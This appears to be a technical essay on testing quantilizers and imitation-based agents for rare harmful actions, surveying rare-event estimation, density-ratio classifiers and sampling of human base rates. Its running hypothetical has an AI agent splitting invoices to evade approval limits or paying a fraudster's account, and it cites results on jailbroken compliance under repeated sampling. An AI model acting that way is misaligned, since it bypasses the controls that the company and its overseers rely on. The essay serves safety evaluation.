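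*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) explains why probability left on wrong tokens fades slowly. It analyses a simplified model learning a context with k equally likely next tokens out of a vocabulary of d. Late in training, after time t, the KL divergence is approximately k(d − k)/(td). The right tokens always share their probability equally in this model, so the whole divergence comes from probability on wrong tokens, and that probability is almost equal to the data-processing cap. Reducing it by a factor of ten therefore takes ten times as much training. When k is much smaller than d, a context with 100 possible continuations retains about 100 times as much misplaced probability as a context with one.

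This suggests that imitators are least accurate where people's choices are most varied. Izzo found the same for strings that are frequent and have many continuations, but LeBrun and colleagues' models did worse on languages with less variety. A difference in what the studies measure may explain the conflict. Zucchet and colleagues look at one next-token distribution at a time, while LeBrun and colleagues compared whole sequences of equal probability across languages. A sequence of a given probability is more unusual in a less varied language. Until someone resolves this conflict, a tester can't use the variety of human behavior in a situation to predict how badly M overweights actions there.

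### The coverage profile and its mirror image

An average of log-ratios can hide a few extreme ones, so an obvious improvement is to count them separately. Chen and colleagues' coverage profile does this for underweighting. KL(H‖M) is the mean log-ratio over human actions, and the coverage profile counts how often an action's log-ratio reaches log N.

Coverage can get worse while KL divergence improves, as Chen and colleagues showed by training small models to find paths through graphs. A hidden rule determined which of several valid paths was correct. The rule picked one kind of path in 90% of the graphs and the opposite kind in the other 10%, and telling the two groups apart was too hard for the model to learn. During fine-tuning, KL divergence kept improving, but coverage peaked around the middle and then got worse.

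The effect can occur with a single choice. Suppose people correctly turn left in 90% of situations and right in the other 10%, and M can't tell the situations apart.

| M's probability of turning left | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|
| KL(H‖M) | 0.69 nats | 0.33 nats |
| Human choices that M underweights at least fivefold | 0% | 10% |
| M's probability of a turn people wouldn't make, on average | 50% | 18% |
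| The same, in the situations where people turn right | 50% | 90% |

Moving from 50% to 90% improves the divergence but worsens coverage, since M now gives the right turns only a tenth of their true probability and best-of-n would need more draws to find them. The last two rows show overweighting, which falls on average while coverage gets worse. But overweighting rises sharply in the rarer situations, which get little weight in both averages.

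In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues made the paths longer, with 8, 16 and 24 layers between start and finish. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length, while coverage stayed about the same. A small share of the graphs followed a rule too hard to learn, and the model's failures on these accounted for most of the divergence but did not worsen the coverage profile. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who wants best-of-n to find good answers, because the underweighting problem is smaller than the divergence on long texts suggests.

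The result provides no similar assurance about overweighting. In the invoice example, M overweights split invoices a thousandfold. The extra probability comes evenly from all other actions, so M underweights those by a factor of about 1.001. Its coverage profile at N = 2 is therefore zero, the best possible value.

Exchanging the two distributions gives the *overweighting profile*, which is M's total probability for actions that it overweights by a factor of r or more. This total is the d of the exceptional set. It is an average over M's own actions, so a tester can best look for it in samples from M. In the invoice example, a tester can expect one split invoice in 1,000 samples from M, but only one in a million human decisions.

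*Stochastic Summaries* (2026) adds a check of this kind to the usual average, held-out loss. It draws 1,000 samples from each model and scores them under the known source of the data. It looks for rule violations only among samples that don't repeat a training example, because repeated examples are automatically valid and would make every model look better. This scoring is possible because the paper, like LeBrun and colleagues, uses a known source in place of people. With real people, a tester can still sample from the model but has to estimate the human probabilities some other way.

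Chen and colleagues offer a way to compare models without knowing the true probabilities. For each candidate, a developer counts the held-out examples to which a rival gives at least N times as much probability, then keeps the candidate whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the graph task, this method picked better checkpoints for best-of-n than choosing the lowest KL divergence did. But the count only covers held-out examples, so it can't detect an overweighted action that nobody took.

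### Likelihood and performance in control tasks

Researchers have found a similar mismatch in model-based reinforcement learning, where agents train a model to assign high likelihood to the observed results of actions, then use it to choose the actions with the highest predicted reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared likelihood with the reward the agent achieved across 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running animal. On test data that covered the full range of states, likelihood showed no clear relation to reward. In the pole task, reward also peaked at a very different point in training from the best validation score.

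They then tried to build a model that had a good likelihood but earned a low reward. They started from a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward, while penalizing any drop in validation likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. The altered model's predictions led to much the same plans as before except at one moment, when a small difference changed the outcome.

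This proves that a validation score can fail to distinguish a good model from a bad one. Lambert and colleagues searched for the bad model deliberately, so their result is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces one. Their models also predicted physics, whereas M predicts people, and the bad model's failure was poor performance at the intended task. A reward model often supplies U, and its held-out accuracy is an average of the same kind as the validation score.

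The choice of test data mattered, however. When Lambert and colleagues measured likelihood only on the trajectories of agents that performed well, models with higher likelihood tended to yield more reward, though with a lot of scatter. Giving more weight in training to states near a good trajectory also improved results when data were scarce. But agents did worse when the training data lay too close to the best trajectory, because the model was then not trained on the small deviations that occur in practice.

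## Searching for high-utility actions

For an imitator, the high-scoring actions an optimizer would pick correspond to Lambert and colleagues' successful trajectories. Human records contain few of these actions, so the tester has to search for them in M.

### The procedure

For one imitator and one intended use, the search has six steps.

1. Choose the situations. They should include some where a harmful action would score well, such as an invoice just above the approval limit.
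2. Fix U and q, and find the cut-off score. With q = 0.01, the tester can draw 10,000 actions from M, score them, and take the 100th-highest score. The share of M above that score is then 1%, give or take about a tenth of that.
3. Choose a search method at least as strong as the optimizer that the developer will deploy.
4. Run the search and keep every action above the cut-off, with its full text and score.
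5. Group these actions into sets that a stranger could recognize from a one-sentence description, such as "pays one invoice in several parts, each below the approval limit". The tester will later have to apply the same description to what people do.
6. Draw fresh actions from M and count how many fall into each set.

The last step needs fresh draws because a search tends to pick out actions that turned up in the sample by chance. Suppose M has 1,000 unusual habits, each with a probability of one in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 actions will contain about ten of them, mostly once each. A habit that appears once will seem to have a probability of one in 1,000, which is 100 times too high. A second sample removes this bias because the tester wrote down which sets to count before drawing it.

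Counting usually relies on a classifier to decide whether an action belongs to a set. If the classifier wrongly accepts one action in 10,000, a set with a true probability of one in 100,000 will look about 11 times as likely as it is. There won't be many accepted actions, so a person should read them all.

The choice of situations matters as much as the search within each one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A tester should therefore try several versions of each situation. Choosing situations at random requires many of them when errors are rare. If M overweights split invoices in only one situation out of 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 random situations for a 95% chance of including one where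 it does.

### Three strengths of search at q = 0.01

In the invoice example, M's probability of splitting could be at most one in 100,000. A tester might want a 95% chance of seeing any high-scoring set whose probability reaches this limit.

The simplest search is to sample the quantilizer's own output. Since the quantilizer makes each action above the cut-off 100 times as likely, a set at the limit turns up once in 1,000 outputs, and the tester needs about 3,000 outputs. Each output takes about 100 draws from M, so the search takes about 300,000 draws in total. The faulty M from the example, which splits invoices once in 1,000 times, is much easier to catch, because the tester has a 96% chance of seeing the problem within 30 outputs.

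Best-of-n with n well above 1/q is a stronger search. With n = 10,000, a set of actions at the probability limit appears in about 9.5% of runs, so 30 runs are enough if actions in the set score highest. This again takes 300,000 draws, but the tester reads 30 winners instead of 3,000 outputs. The winners also show what the agent would do if the developer later lowered q to 1 in 10,000.

However, best-of-n can miss actions that the weaker search finds. In the earlier case where phoning the manager scores highest and M gives it a probability of 0.5%, the best of 10,000 draws is almost always a phone call, while the quantilizer still splits one invoice in ten. The procedure therefore keeps every action above the cut-off. A tester who keeps only the winners should remove each set it finds and search again.

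An adversarial search draws from a modified version of M. The tester might train a copy of M by reinforcement learning to score well on U, or guide M towards high scores while it writes. A search that always produces an action from the set A must have a KL divergence from M of at least log(1/M(A)), which is 11.5 nats if M(A) is one in 100,000 and 18.4 nats if it is one in 100 million. A tester who cares about sets with probabilities down to one in 100 million should therefore allow the search a KL budget of at least 18.4 nats, compared with the quantilizer's own divergence of 4.6 nats. The budget may have to be larger in practice, because a search that settles on one wording of a plan reaches only a small part of the set's probability.

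An adversarial search finds possible actions but does not measure how often M would take them. If M assigns one of these actions a probability of one in a trillion, the quantilizer would take it at most once in ten billion decisions. The tester can usually drop such an action without checking what people do.

| | Quantilizer's output | Best of 10,000 | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from M | 300,000 | 300,000 | Depends on the training method |
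| Actions to read | 3,000 | 30 | All that the search returns |
| Can find | Sets above the cut-off with a probability of at least 1 in 100,000 | The same, if no common action scores higher | High-scoring sets that are far rarer |
| Misses | Rarer sets, and sets below the cut-off | Harmful actions that a common action outscores | Sets to which the training signal does not lead |

### When sampling the quantilizer is enough

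A tester should always begin with a few hundred of the quantilizer's outputs, since those are the actions the agent will take. These are enough to find common faults, but the tester should also look beyond them for faults that are rare and harmful.

Suppose M assigns a probability of one in 100 million to paying an invoice into a new bank account named in an unverified email. This action scores well because it pays the invoice promptly, but the company could lose the whole amount to a fraudster. The quantilizer may do this once in a million decisions, or about once a year in a busy company. The tester would need three million outputs, and therefore 300 million draws from M, to have a 95% chance of seeing it beforehand.

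Angell and colleagues show how much a small sample can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained language models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely token at each step. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. An automatic judge scored the answers, so the second figure may be too high. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never complied.

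Sampling the quantilizer also doesn't show what it would do if U changed. Suppose U at first deducts a bank fee for each payment, which puts splitting an invoice just below the cut-off. The quantilizer then never splits one, however long the tester watches. If the bank drops its fee and the developer updates U, the quantilizer may split one invoice in ten.

A tester who has kept all the original draws from M can score them again with the new U. Draws from a search aimed at the old U are less useful because they leave out most of what scored badly under it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, measured this effect on a small story-writing model. They estimated how often its stories exceeded a high toxicity score, then lowered the threshold, which made the event about 6.6 times as common. When they reused the old samples,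 two methods that had learned to target the original event underestimated the new probability by about 60%. Their own method, which draws every token from the original model, was off by 1% to 14%, depending on the variant.

### Learning where to look from weaker agents

An adversarial search needs a signal to follow, and rare failures provide almost none. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found an early way around this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They tested agents that had to drive a simulated car without hitting a wall, and agents that had to keep a simulated human body standing. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, although it had trained for only about 300,000.

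Agents fail more often early in training, so Uesato and colleagues used the training records to fit a network that predicts which starting conditions lead to failure. They then sampled many starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

| Median of five agents | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
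| Episodes to find a failure, learned predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Speed-up in hours, including training the predictor | 27 times | 61 times |

Estimating how often the agents failed was harder than finding one failure, because an estimate needs samples from all the conditions where an agent is prone to fail. The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, only 14-fold for driving and 34-fold for the humanoid. Uesato and colleagues prove that the fastest way to find a failure is to test the worst starting condition repeatedly. For estimating the failure rate, the best method samples each condition in proportion to its usual probability times the square root of its chance of failure.

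These searches looked for bad starting conditions, so for an imitator they are most relevant to choosing which situations to test. A tester could train a predictor on earlier checkpoints of M, then concentrate on the situations where it predicts harmful high-scoring actions. This assumes that weaker models fail in ways related to M's failures, which may not be true of imitators. If M splits invoices because it learned from fraud cases and auditing manuals, a checkpoint that has not yet learned from them may never split invoices.

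Uesato and colleagues also tried the simpler method of rerunning every situation in which the agent had failed during training. It often worked well, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle exactly those situations and still failed in others. Developers can expect the same problem if they train M on the actions a test uncovered and then repeat that test.

### Estimating very small probabilities

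Once the search has produced a set of actions, the tester has to estimate the probability that M takes an action in the set. Simple counting needs about 100 hits for a relative standard error of 10%, which means about ten million draws if the set has a probability of one in 100,000. Several methods need fewer draws, but they estimate only M's side of the overweighting ratio. The tester must be able to compute the model's probabilities or restart it from the same half-finished action a thousand times, and neither is possible with a human clerk. Estimating how often people take these actions requires other methods.

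Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution G, called the proposal, under which the set is common. It corrects for the alteration by weighting each draw:

M(A) ≈ the average over draws from G of M(a)/G(a), counting draws outside A as zero.

The average is correct in expectation as long as G can produce everything in A that M can. But a single estimate can be far off if G rarely produces one way of doing the same thing. Suppose M splits invoices into equal halves one time in a million and into staggered instalments nine times in a million, for a total probability of one in 100,000. The search mostly found equal halves, so G produces halves 50% of the time and instalments 0.01% of the time. In 1,000 draws from G, the tester has about a 90% chance of seeing no instalments, and will then estimate the total at one in a million, ten times too low. If one instalment plan does appear,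 its weight is so large that the estimate comes out about nine times too high. When none appear, all the observed weights are equal, so the tester can't tell from them that the estimate is too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that the observed weights cannot show whether the proposal covers paths that nobody has sampled. They build the proposal by fine-tuning a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for concentrating on a few versions of the event. For single words that GPT-2 Small produced between once in 10 million and once in 100 million outputs, their method, including training the copy, took less than 1/800 of the computing that plain sampling would have needed.

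The advantage disappears for more common events. When the event was three particular words in order, the method needed more computation than plain sampling at a probability of about one in 10,000. It reduced computation by a factor of 1.4 at three in 100,000 and 7.6 at six in a million. So the reduction may be modest for a limit like the one on split invoices. The estimates in these comparisons could also be wrong by a factor of ten, which is too imprecise to tell whether a set close to its limit exceeds it.

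Angell and colleagues build the proposal distribution by adding a "harmful" direction to the model's internal activations. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from about 500 samples. Finding the direction requires examples of the harmful behaviour, which the tester's search can supply.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with methods that need no examples. They measured how often a random input makes a small language model give a particular token the highest probability. The models had one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities, computed from about 4.3 billion random inputs per case, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling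 to produce most of the events even once.

The importance sampling method uses the model's gradients to find inputs that make the target token more likely. The alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or outputs and calculates the rare probability from the fit. The better of two versions splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 1,000 recorded activations into a million artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, so the estimate can be wrong however many inputs the tester records.

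Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by the better extrapolation method, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because it can work when no search would succeed. For example, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output of a secure hash function, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the function as random. The main limitation for testing a quantilizer is that these experiments involved single tokens and random inputs, while M's risky actions are long texts that it samples in a fixed situation.

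Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. Suppose that M, in a version that just meets the company's limit, always goes through the same four stages when it splits an invoice:

| Stage | Share of runs that go on to it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the approval limit | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Notes that smaller payments need no approval | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |
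| Drafts two smaller payments | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Submits both | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

The tester starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 of them reach the first stage. The tester copies these at random until there are 1,000 again, lets each copy continue independently, and does the same at every later stage. Multiplying the shares of runs that reach each of the four stages gives an estimate of the probability. In the ideal case, the estimate from these 4,000 partial runs has a standard error of about 29%, and plain sampling would need about 1.2 million runs to match it. But the estimate leaves out any cases where M splits invoices without looking up the limit.

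Gains in practice can be far smaller than this roughly 300-fold saving. Liu and colleagues use a related method that groups half-written texts and gives more continuations to promising groups. It weights the texts so that the estimate stays correct on average under any grouping. For a toxic story with a probability of about one in 100,000, their best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. The better versions grouped texts in their early stages by the model's internal activations. Grouping by the toxicity of the text so far was less efficient than plain sampling, because a story's opening words seldom reveal how it will end. An agent's harmful plan may be just as hard to recognize from its first steps.

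Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied multilevel splitting to internal activations on Wu and Hilton's test cases. They also proposed a way to score estimates that takes account of which mistakes are worse. For a true probability p and an estimate x, their loss is

the integral from p to x of (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, which is a common result of a failed search. The parameter α sets the balance between errors in the two directions. After the rescaling that Parulekar and Liu use to compare events of different rarity, and with ε close to zero, a tenfold error costs:

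| | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate ten times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Estimate ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The ranking of the methods depended on α. At α = 1.5, multilevel splitting had the lowest loss for two of the three models and roughly tied for the third. At α = 2, Wu and Hilton's better extrapolation method beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. Someone testing an imitator should choose α above 1.5, since an underestimate can let a dangerous model pass, which is worse than the extra checking an overestimate leads to. The loss is still smallest when the estimate is exactly right, so it doesn't reward deliberate exaggeration. Calculating the loss requires the true probability, so the tester can use it only to compare methods on sets of actions that occur often enough to count, and the method that does best there may do worse on rarer sets.

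### Extrapolating from the actions already seen

Fitting a curve to the most extreme results so far and extending it to unobserved results would take even less computation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for the worst of many queries to a model. They took the ten queries with the highest probabilities of eliciting a harmful output, fitted a straight line on a suitable scale, and extended it to sets of up to 90,000 queries. Forecasts from at most 1,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The researchers caution that forecasts from ten points depend heavily on which queries are in the sample.

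Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, examined the tail index, a number that describes how slowly extreme scores become rarer. An index of zero means that they thin out exponentially, and a positive index means that they thin out more slowly. Zhou asked whether the index could distinguish four language models by the toxicity of their outputs once average and typical extreme toxicity were equal. It could not, but Zhou's checks caught three misleading results on the way:

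- With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model seemed to raise its index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. A standard test of fit had raised no objection to the smaller sample.
- The toxicity scores could not exceed 1 and bunched up just below it, which made the tails look heavy. When Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale, the tails were light.
- Two models differed at one of the five thresholds for an "extreme" score, but not at the others.

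The second problem also affects the search. If U comes from a classifier whose scores bunch up near a maximum, small errors in the scores largely determine which actions rank highest.

Zhou compared models rather than predicting unseen probabilities, but such predictions depend on the same index. Suppose the true index is zero and a certain score is 10,000 times rarer than the threshold where the fitted tail begins. An estimated index of 0.1 would make that score look about 15 times as common as it is, and an estimate of 0.28 about 100 times. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models' indices takes about 1,570 extreme scores from each model. A fitted tail can therefore suggest which situations to search next, but it is too imprecise to show that M is below a limit.

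## Estimating how often people would take the actions found

The search gives the tester a list of high-scoring sets of actions and M's estimated probability for each. A high probability is a fault only if people take the actions less often than M does. If M phones the manager for approval in 2% of decisions and 2% of clerks do the same, M is accurate, however well a phone call scores. So the tester also needs an estimate of H for each set, except where the company already forbids every action in it. The company would probably forbid splitting invoices, but it is still a convenient example for the arithmetic.

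### Counting human decisions

If none of n independent human decisions falls into a set, the tester can be 95% confident that people take actions in that set at a rate of at most 3/n. At any higher rate, a sample of this size would contain at least one case more than 95% of the time. In the invoice example, M splits one invoice in 1,000. A sample of 30,000 human decisions without a split invoice limits the human rate to one in 10,000, so the overweighting ratio is at least 10. In general, to show a ratio of at least R for a set with probability m under M, the tester needs

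n = 3R/m human decisions without a case.

A sample of 3,000 decisions without a case is too small to rule out a human rate of one in 1,000, the same as M's. Clerks actually split one invoice in a million, so a sample of 30,000 decisions has a 97% chance of containing no cases and is likely to distinguish their rate from M's.

A search usually returns many sets of actions. Suppose it returns 100, and people take the actions in each slightly more than once in 10,000 times. About five sets will then be missing from the 30,000 decisions by chance, and the tester will overstate their ratios. The usual correction divides the 5% risk equally among the sets, which leaves 0.05% for each. The 3 in the rule becomes log(100/0.05), or 7.6, so the tester needs about 76,000 decisions. This correction holds even if the sets overlap, and the number of decisions grows slowly with the number of sets, reaching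 about 99,000 for 1,000 sets. The tester can use one human sample for all the sets from the same situation, but needs a new sample for each new situation.

If people do split an invoice now and then, the tester needs more decisions to show a tenfold ratio:

| Split invoices in the human sample | Decisions needed for one set | Decisions needed for 100 sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 76,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 100,000 |
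| 2 | 63,000 | 121,000 |

These numbers hold only if the decisions are independent, and in company records they rarely are. Suppose one clerk in 500 has a habit of splitting every second invoice, and nobody else does it. People then split one invoice in 1,000, the same rate as M. But if the 30,000 decisions come from 100 clerks, there is an 82% chance that none of them has the habit, and the tester will wrongly find a tenfold ratio. The tester should therefore sample many people and take few decisions from each.

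Relevant cases can also go unrecorded. If auditors notice only one split invoice in ten, then from 30,000 decisions without a recorded case we can conclude only that the true rate is at most one in 1,000, which is no evidence against M.

The tester must also decide whose decisions to count. H depends on how much the description of the situation includes, because a particular clerk on a particular morning may be almost certain to do one thing. For a fair comparison, the description should include exactly what M receives as input. If M's prompt mentions only a $12,000 invoice and an approval limit, the sample should cover the whole range of clerks and companies that fit the prompt. A sample from one strictly audited company would make M look worse than it is.

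### Descriptions before counts

A tester who chooses the sets after reading the human records can make M pass or fail at will. Almost every exact text that M writes is missing from the records, so the tester can get a count of zero by describing an action narrowly enough. Widening the description from "splits an invoice" to "pays in an unusual way" adds human cases and lowers the ratio.

Honest testers can make the same mistake. Suppose M and people share 1,000 harmless habits, each with a probability of one in 5,000 per decision. Each habit will appear six times, on average, in 30,000 human decisions, but two or three of the 1,000 won't appear. A tester who searches the records for things that M does and people don't will find exactly those habits, and the counting rule will seem to show that M overweights them at least twofold. This happens because the tester has in effect tried all 1,000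 sets but corrected for only three.

The tester should therefore write the descriptions from M's actions alone, then count cases in human records that nobody has looked at yet. If the records suggested a set, the tester can count again in a fresh batch, where each of these habits has only about a one in 400 chance of being absent. Whoever sorts the actions into sets should receive M's and people's actions mixed and unlabeled.

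### Showing that M is faithful

A count of zero can expose a fault in M, but to show that M is accurate, the tester has to see people take the action. If people take it ten times in a sample where M would also take it ten times, the ratio is at most 1.84 with 95% confidence. Showing that the ratio is at most 2 therefore takes about ten cases, while a limit of 10 takes two and a limit of 1.5 takes 21.

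The tester should plan for more than ten expected cases, because chance can bring the count below what is needed. A perfectly accurate imitator passes only 54% of the time when ten cases are expected, and 87% of the time when 25 are expected. Expecting 25 cases requires 25,000 human decisions for a set of actions that M takes once in 1,000 times, and 2.5 million for a set at the invoice company's limit of one in 100,000.

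If M must pass on every set, no correction for testing many sets is needed here, because a faulty M would have to pass on the set where it is faulty, and the chance of that stays at 5%. But an accurate M with an 87% chance of passing each of 100 independent sets would almost never pass them all. Certifying a long list of sets therefore needs even larger samples, which few organizations have.

### Experiments with people, and judges

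When records are scarce, the tester can place people in the situations that the search found. At two minutes per invoice, 30,000 decisions take 1,000 hours of work. The method assumes that people act in an experiment as they would at their desks. Clerks who know they are being watched may split fewer invoices than usual, which would exaggerate M's error. Others may be more careless because no real supplier is waiting, which would hide the error.

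Starting people partway through an action, as multilevel splitting does for M, would save time but would probably make the estimate too low. For example, the tester could give clerks two smaller payments already drafted and record how many submit them. But the few clerks who would have drafted those payments themselves are probably more willing to submit them than a random clerk is. The low estimate would make M look worse than it is.

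Asking experienced people how often their colleagues would take an action takes less work. But their answers depend on what they have seen, so the counting rule still applies. A supervisor who has watched clerks handle 5,000 such invoices without splitting one has evidence that the rate is below three in 5,000, which would make M's ratio at least 1.7. Twenty supervisors with separate experience of that size cover 100,000 decisions, enough to show a ratio of at least 33 if they would have noticed, remembered and reported any split. They could only guess at a ratio measured against a rate of one in a million.

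Judges may also start rating whether an action is sensible or allowed instead of how common it is. The tester can check for this by including some actions whose frequency is known. These should preferably be rare, since a judge who is accurate about common actions may not be accurate about rare ones. Judges are still useful for deciding which sets to count first.

### Training a classifier

Counting requires a description of each set. A classifier can compare actions without one by learning to tell M's high-scoring actions from people's. Let c(a) be its probability that action a came from M, after training on equal numbers of both. If M* and H* are the two distributions restricted to actions above the cut-off, the share of a's appearances that come from M is M*(a)/(M*(a) + H*(a)). An ideal classifier outputs this share, so its odds are the ratio:

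c(a)/(1 − c(a)) = M*(a)/H*(a).

If the training classes are unequal, the tester has to correct the odds for their proportions, as *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) and *E-valuator* (2025) both explain. A second correction is necessary because M and people may reach the cut-off at different rates. The overweighting ratio is then

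M(a)/H(a) = c(a)/(1 − c(a)) × (human examples/M's examples) × (M's share above the cut-off/people's share).

In the invoice example, split invoices make up 10% of M's high-scoring actions and 0.011% of people's. If the classifier sees equal numbers of M's and people's high-scoring actions, it should give a split invoice a probability of about 0.9989 of coming from M, which is odds of about 900 to 1. Since 1% of M's actions and 0.9% of people's score above the cut-off, we multiply the odds by 1/0.9 and find that M splits invoices about 1,000 times as often as people do.

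A real classifier is unlikely to find the true ratio. Of 100,000 human decisions, about 900 score above the cut-off, and most likely none of these is a split invoice. A matching sample from M contains about 90 split invoices. If all the split invoices in the training data come from M, nothing in the data stops the classifier's output for them from rising towards 1. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) describes this drift towards 0 and 1 when two samples are nearly separable. Depending on how long training lasts, the classifier might report a ratio of 200 or 50,000, but the data show only that the true ratio is at least 33.

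A classifier's calibration is hardest to check for outputs near 1, which is where it matters. The classifier is calibrated if, for example, 99% of the actions to which it gives 0.99 came from M. An output of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that the action came from M rather than a human, and 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1. If the classifier is calibrated, only about one in 1,000 of the actions given 0.999 came from a human, so the tester needs about 10,000 of them to find ten human cases.

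Even a calibrated classifier can be wrong about individual actions. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that recalibration is possible even when the learned ratio is a poor approximation of the true one. In the extreme case, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated when the two classes are equally common, but it estimates every ratio as 1.

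Attempts to repair the tail afterwards are limited by the same lack of data. In the simulations of *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026), it was better not to recalibrate when the tail contained few cases, and the results did not identify a number of cases that is always safe. *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) used a more stable calculation to remove the infinite ratios a calibrated classifier had produced, but large tail errors remained. In forensic statistics, *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026) suggests pooling similar cases when there are too few to calibrate separately. For an imitator, pooling gives an average ratio, which can hide split invoices among harmless payments.

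Ratio estimates can also fail on long texts, because small differences per word add up. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that when two distributions are far apart, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate while its ratio estimates are poor. This problem, which they call the density chasm, appeared once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. In their simplest example, a classifier's single adjustable parameter was still far from the right value after 10,000 samples, and exponentially more data brought only a linear improvement. An imitator that differs from people by 0.05 nats per word, as Jumelet and Zuidema's small GPT-2 did from its grammar, reaches 25 nats in 500 words, and most of that difference may be style.

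Rhodes and Xu's team handle a large difference between the two distributions by building a chain of intermediate datasets, estimating the ratio for each neighbouring pair, and multiplying the results. For discrete data, they build the intermediate examples by combining parts of one sample with parts of the other. For plans, that would mean joining half of a clerk's action to half of M's, and the result may make no sense as an action. A tester can instead reduce the difference by giving the classifier only the effects of each action, such as the payments made and the approvals requested. This removes differences of style, but also anything else that the summary of effects leaves out.

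Estimating the ratio for each step of an agent's action and multiplying the results doesn't help. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the steps are independent and alike, the mean square of the ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps. A mean square of 1.1 per step becomes about 14,000 over 100 steps, so a few sequences dominate any average. The survey also confirms that where one process produces actions absent from the other, the data can support only bounds, which is what the counting rule provides.

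For a KL-regularized optimizer, the tester may need only the average log overweighting ratio over the optimizer's own actions, which is the term that a KL budget doesn't limit. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026) study this kind of average in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*. They prove that even perfect knowledge of both distributions in the ratio doesn't guarantee a narrow confidence interval when there are few samples from the distribution being averaged over, here the optimizer's actions. They propose including those samples when training the ratio estimator. This often reduced the error in their benchmarks, but it can't supply examples of human behavior that nobody has observed.

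Some failures are easy to spot. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends plotting histograms of the estimated log-ratios for both samples, because separate histograms indicate that the distributions overlap too little. A tester can also train several classifiers and see whether they agree, or check that the estimated M(a)/H(a) averages 1 over human actions. But in the invoice example, if the human sample contained no split invoices and the estimates for every other action were perfect, the average would be 0.999, which is too close to 1 for this last check to reveal the missing actions.

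The classifier is therefore better at finding differences than at measuring them. If it gives a group of actions extreme odds, the tester can describe the group in a sentence and count how many actions in fresh records fit that description.

### The betting game

LessWrong's *Quantilization* lists a 2015 post by Taylor on quantilizers and conservative costs. The forum discussion of that post includes a proposed game in which one system takes an action and another bets, at some odds, that the action came from the AI and not from the base distribution.

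The game closely matches the quantilizer's guarantee. The payout takes the place of the unknown harm in the original proof, and the bettor searches for the payout that is worst for M. If M's overweighting ratio is at most r everywhere, any bet that never pays a negative amount and pays at most 1 on average when people act will pay at most r on average when M acts. A bettor who can reliably earn more than r has therefore found a set that M overweights by more than r.

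Betting also lets a tester extend the sample, whereas the counting rule is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) gives the example of a drug trial that is inconclusive after 100 participants, where recruiting more and testing again invalidates an ordinary test. In the invoice example, a tester who uses the counting rule, starts with 30,000 decisions, and extends the sample to 47,000 after one case and to 63,000 after a second has up to a 9.4% chance of a wrong verdict instead of 5%.

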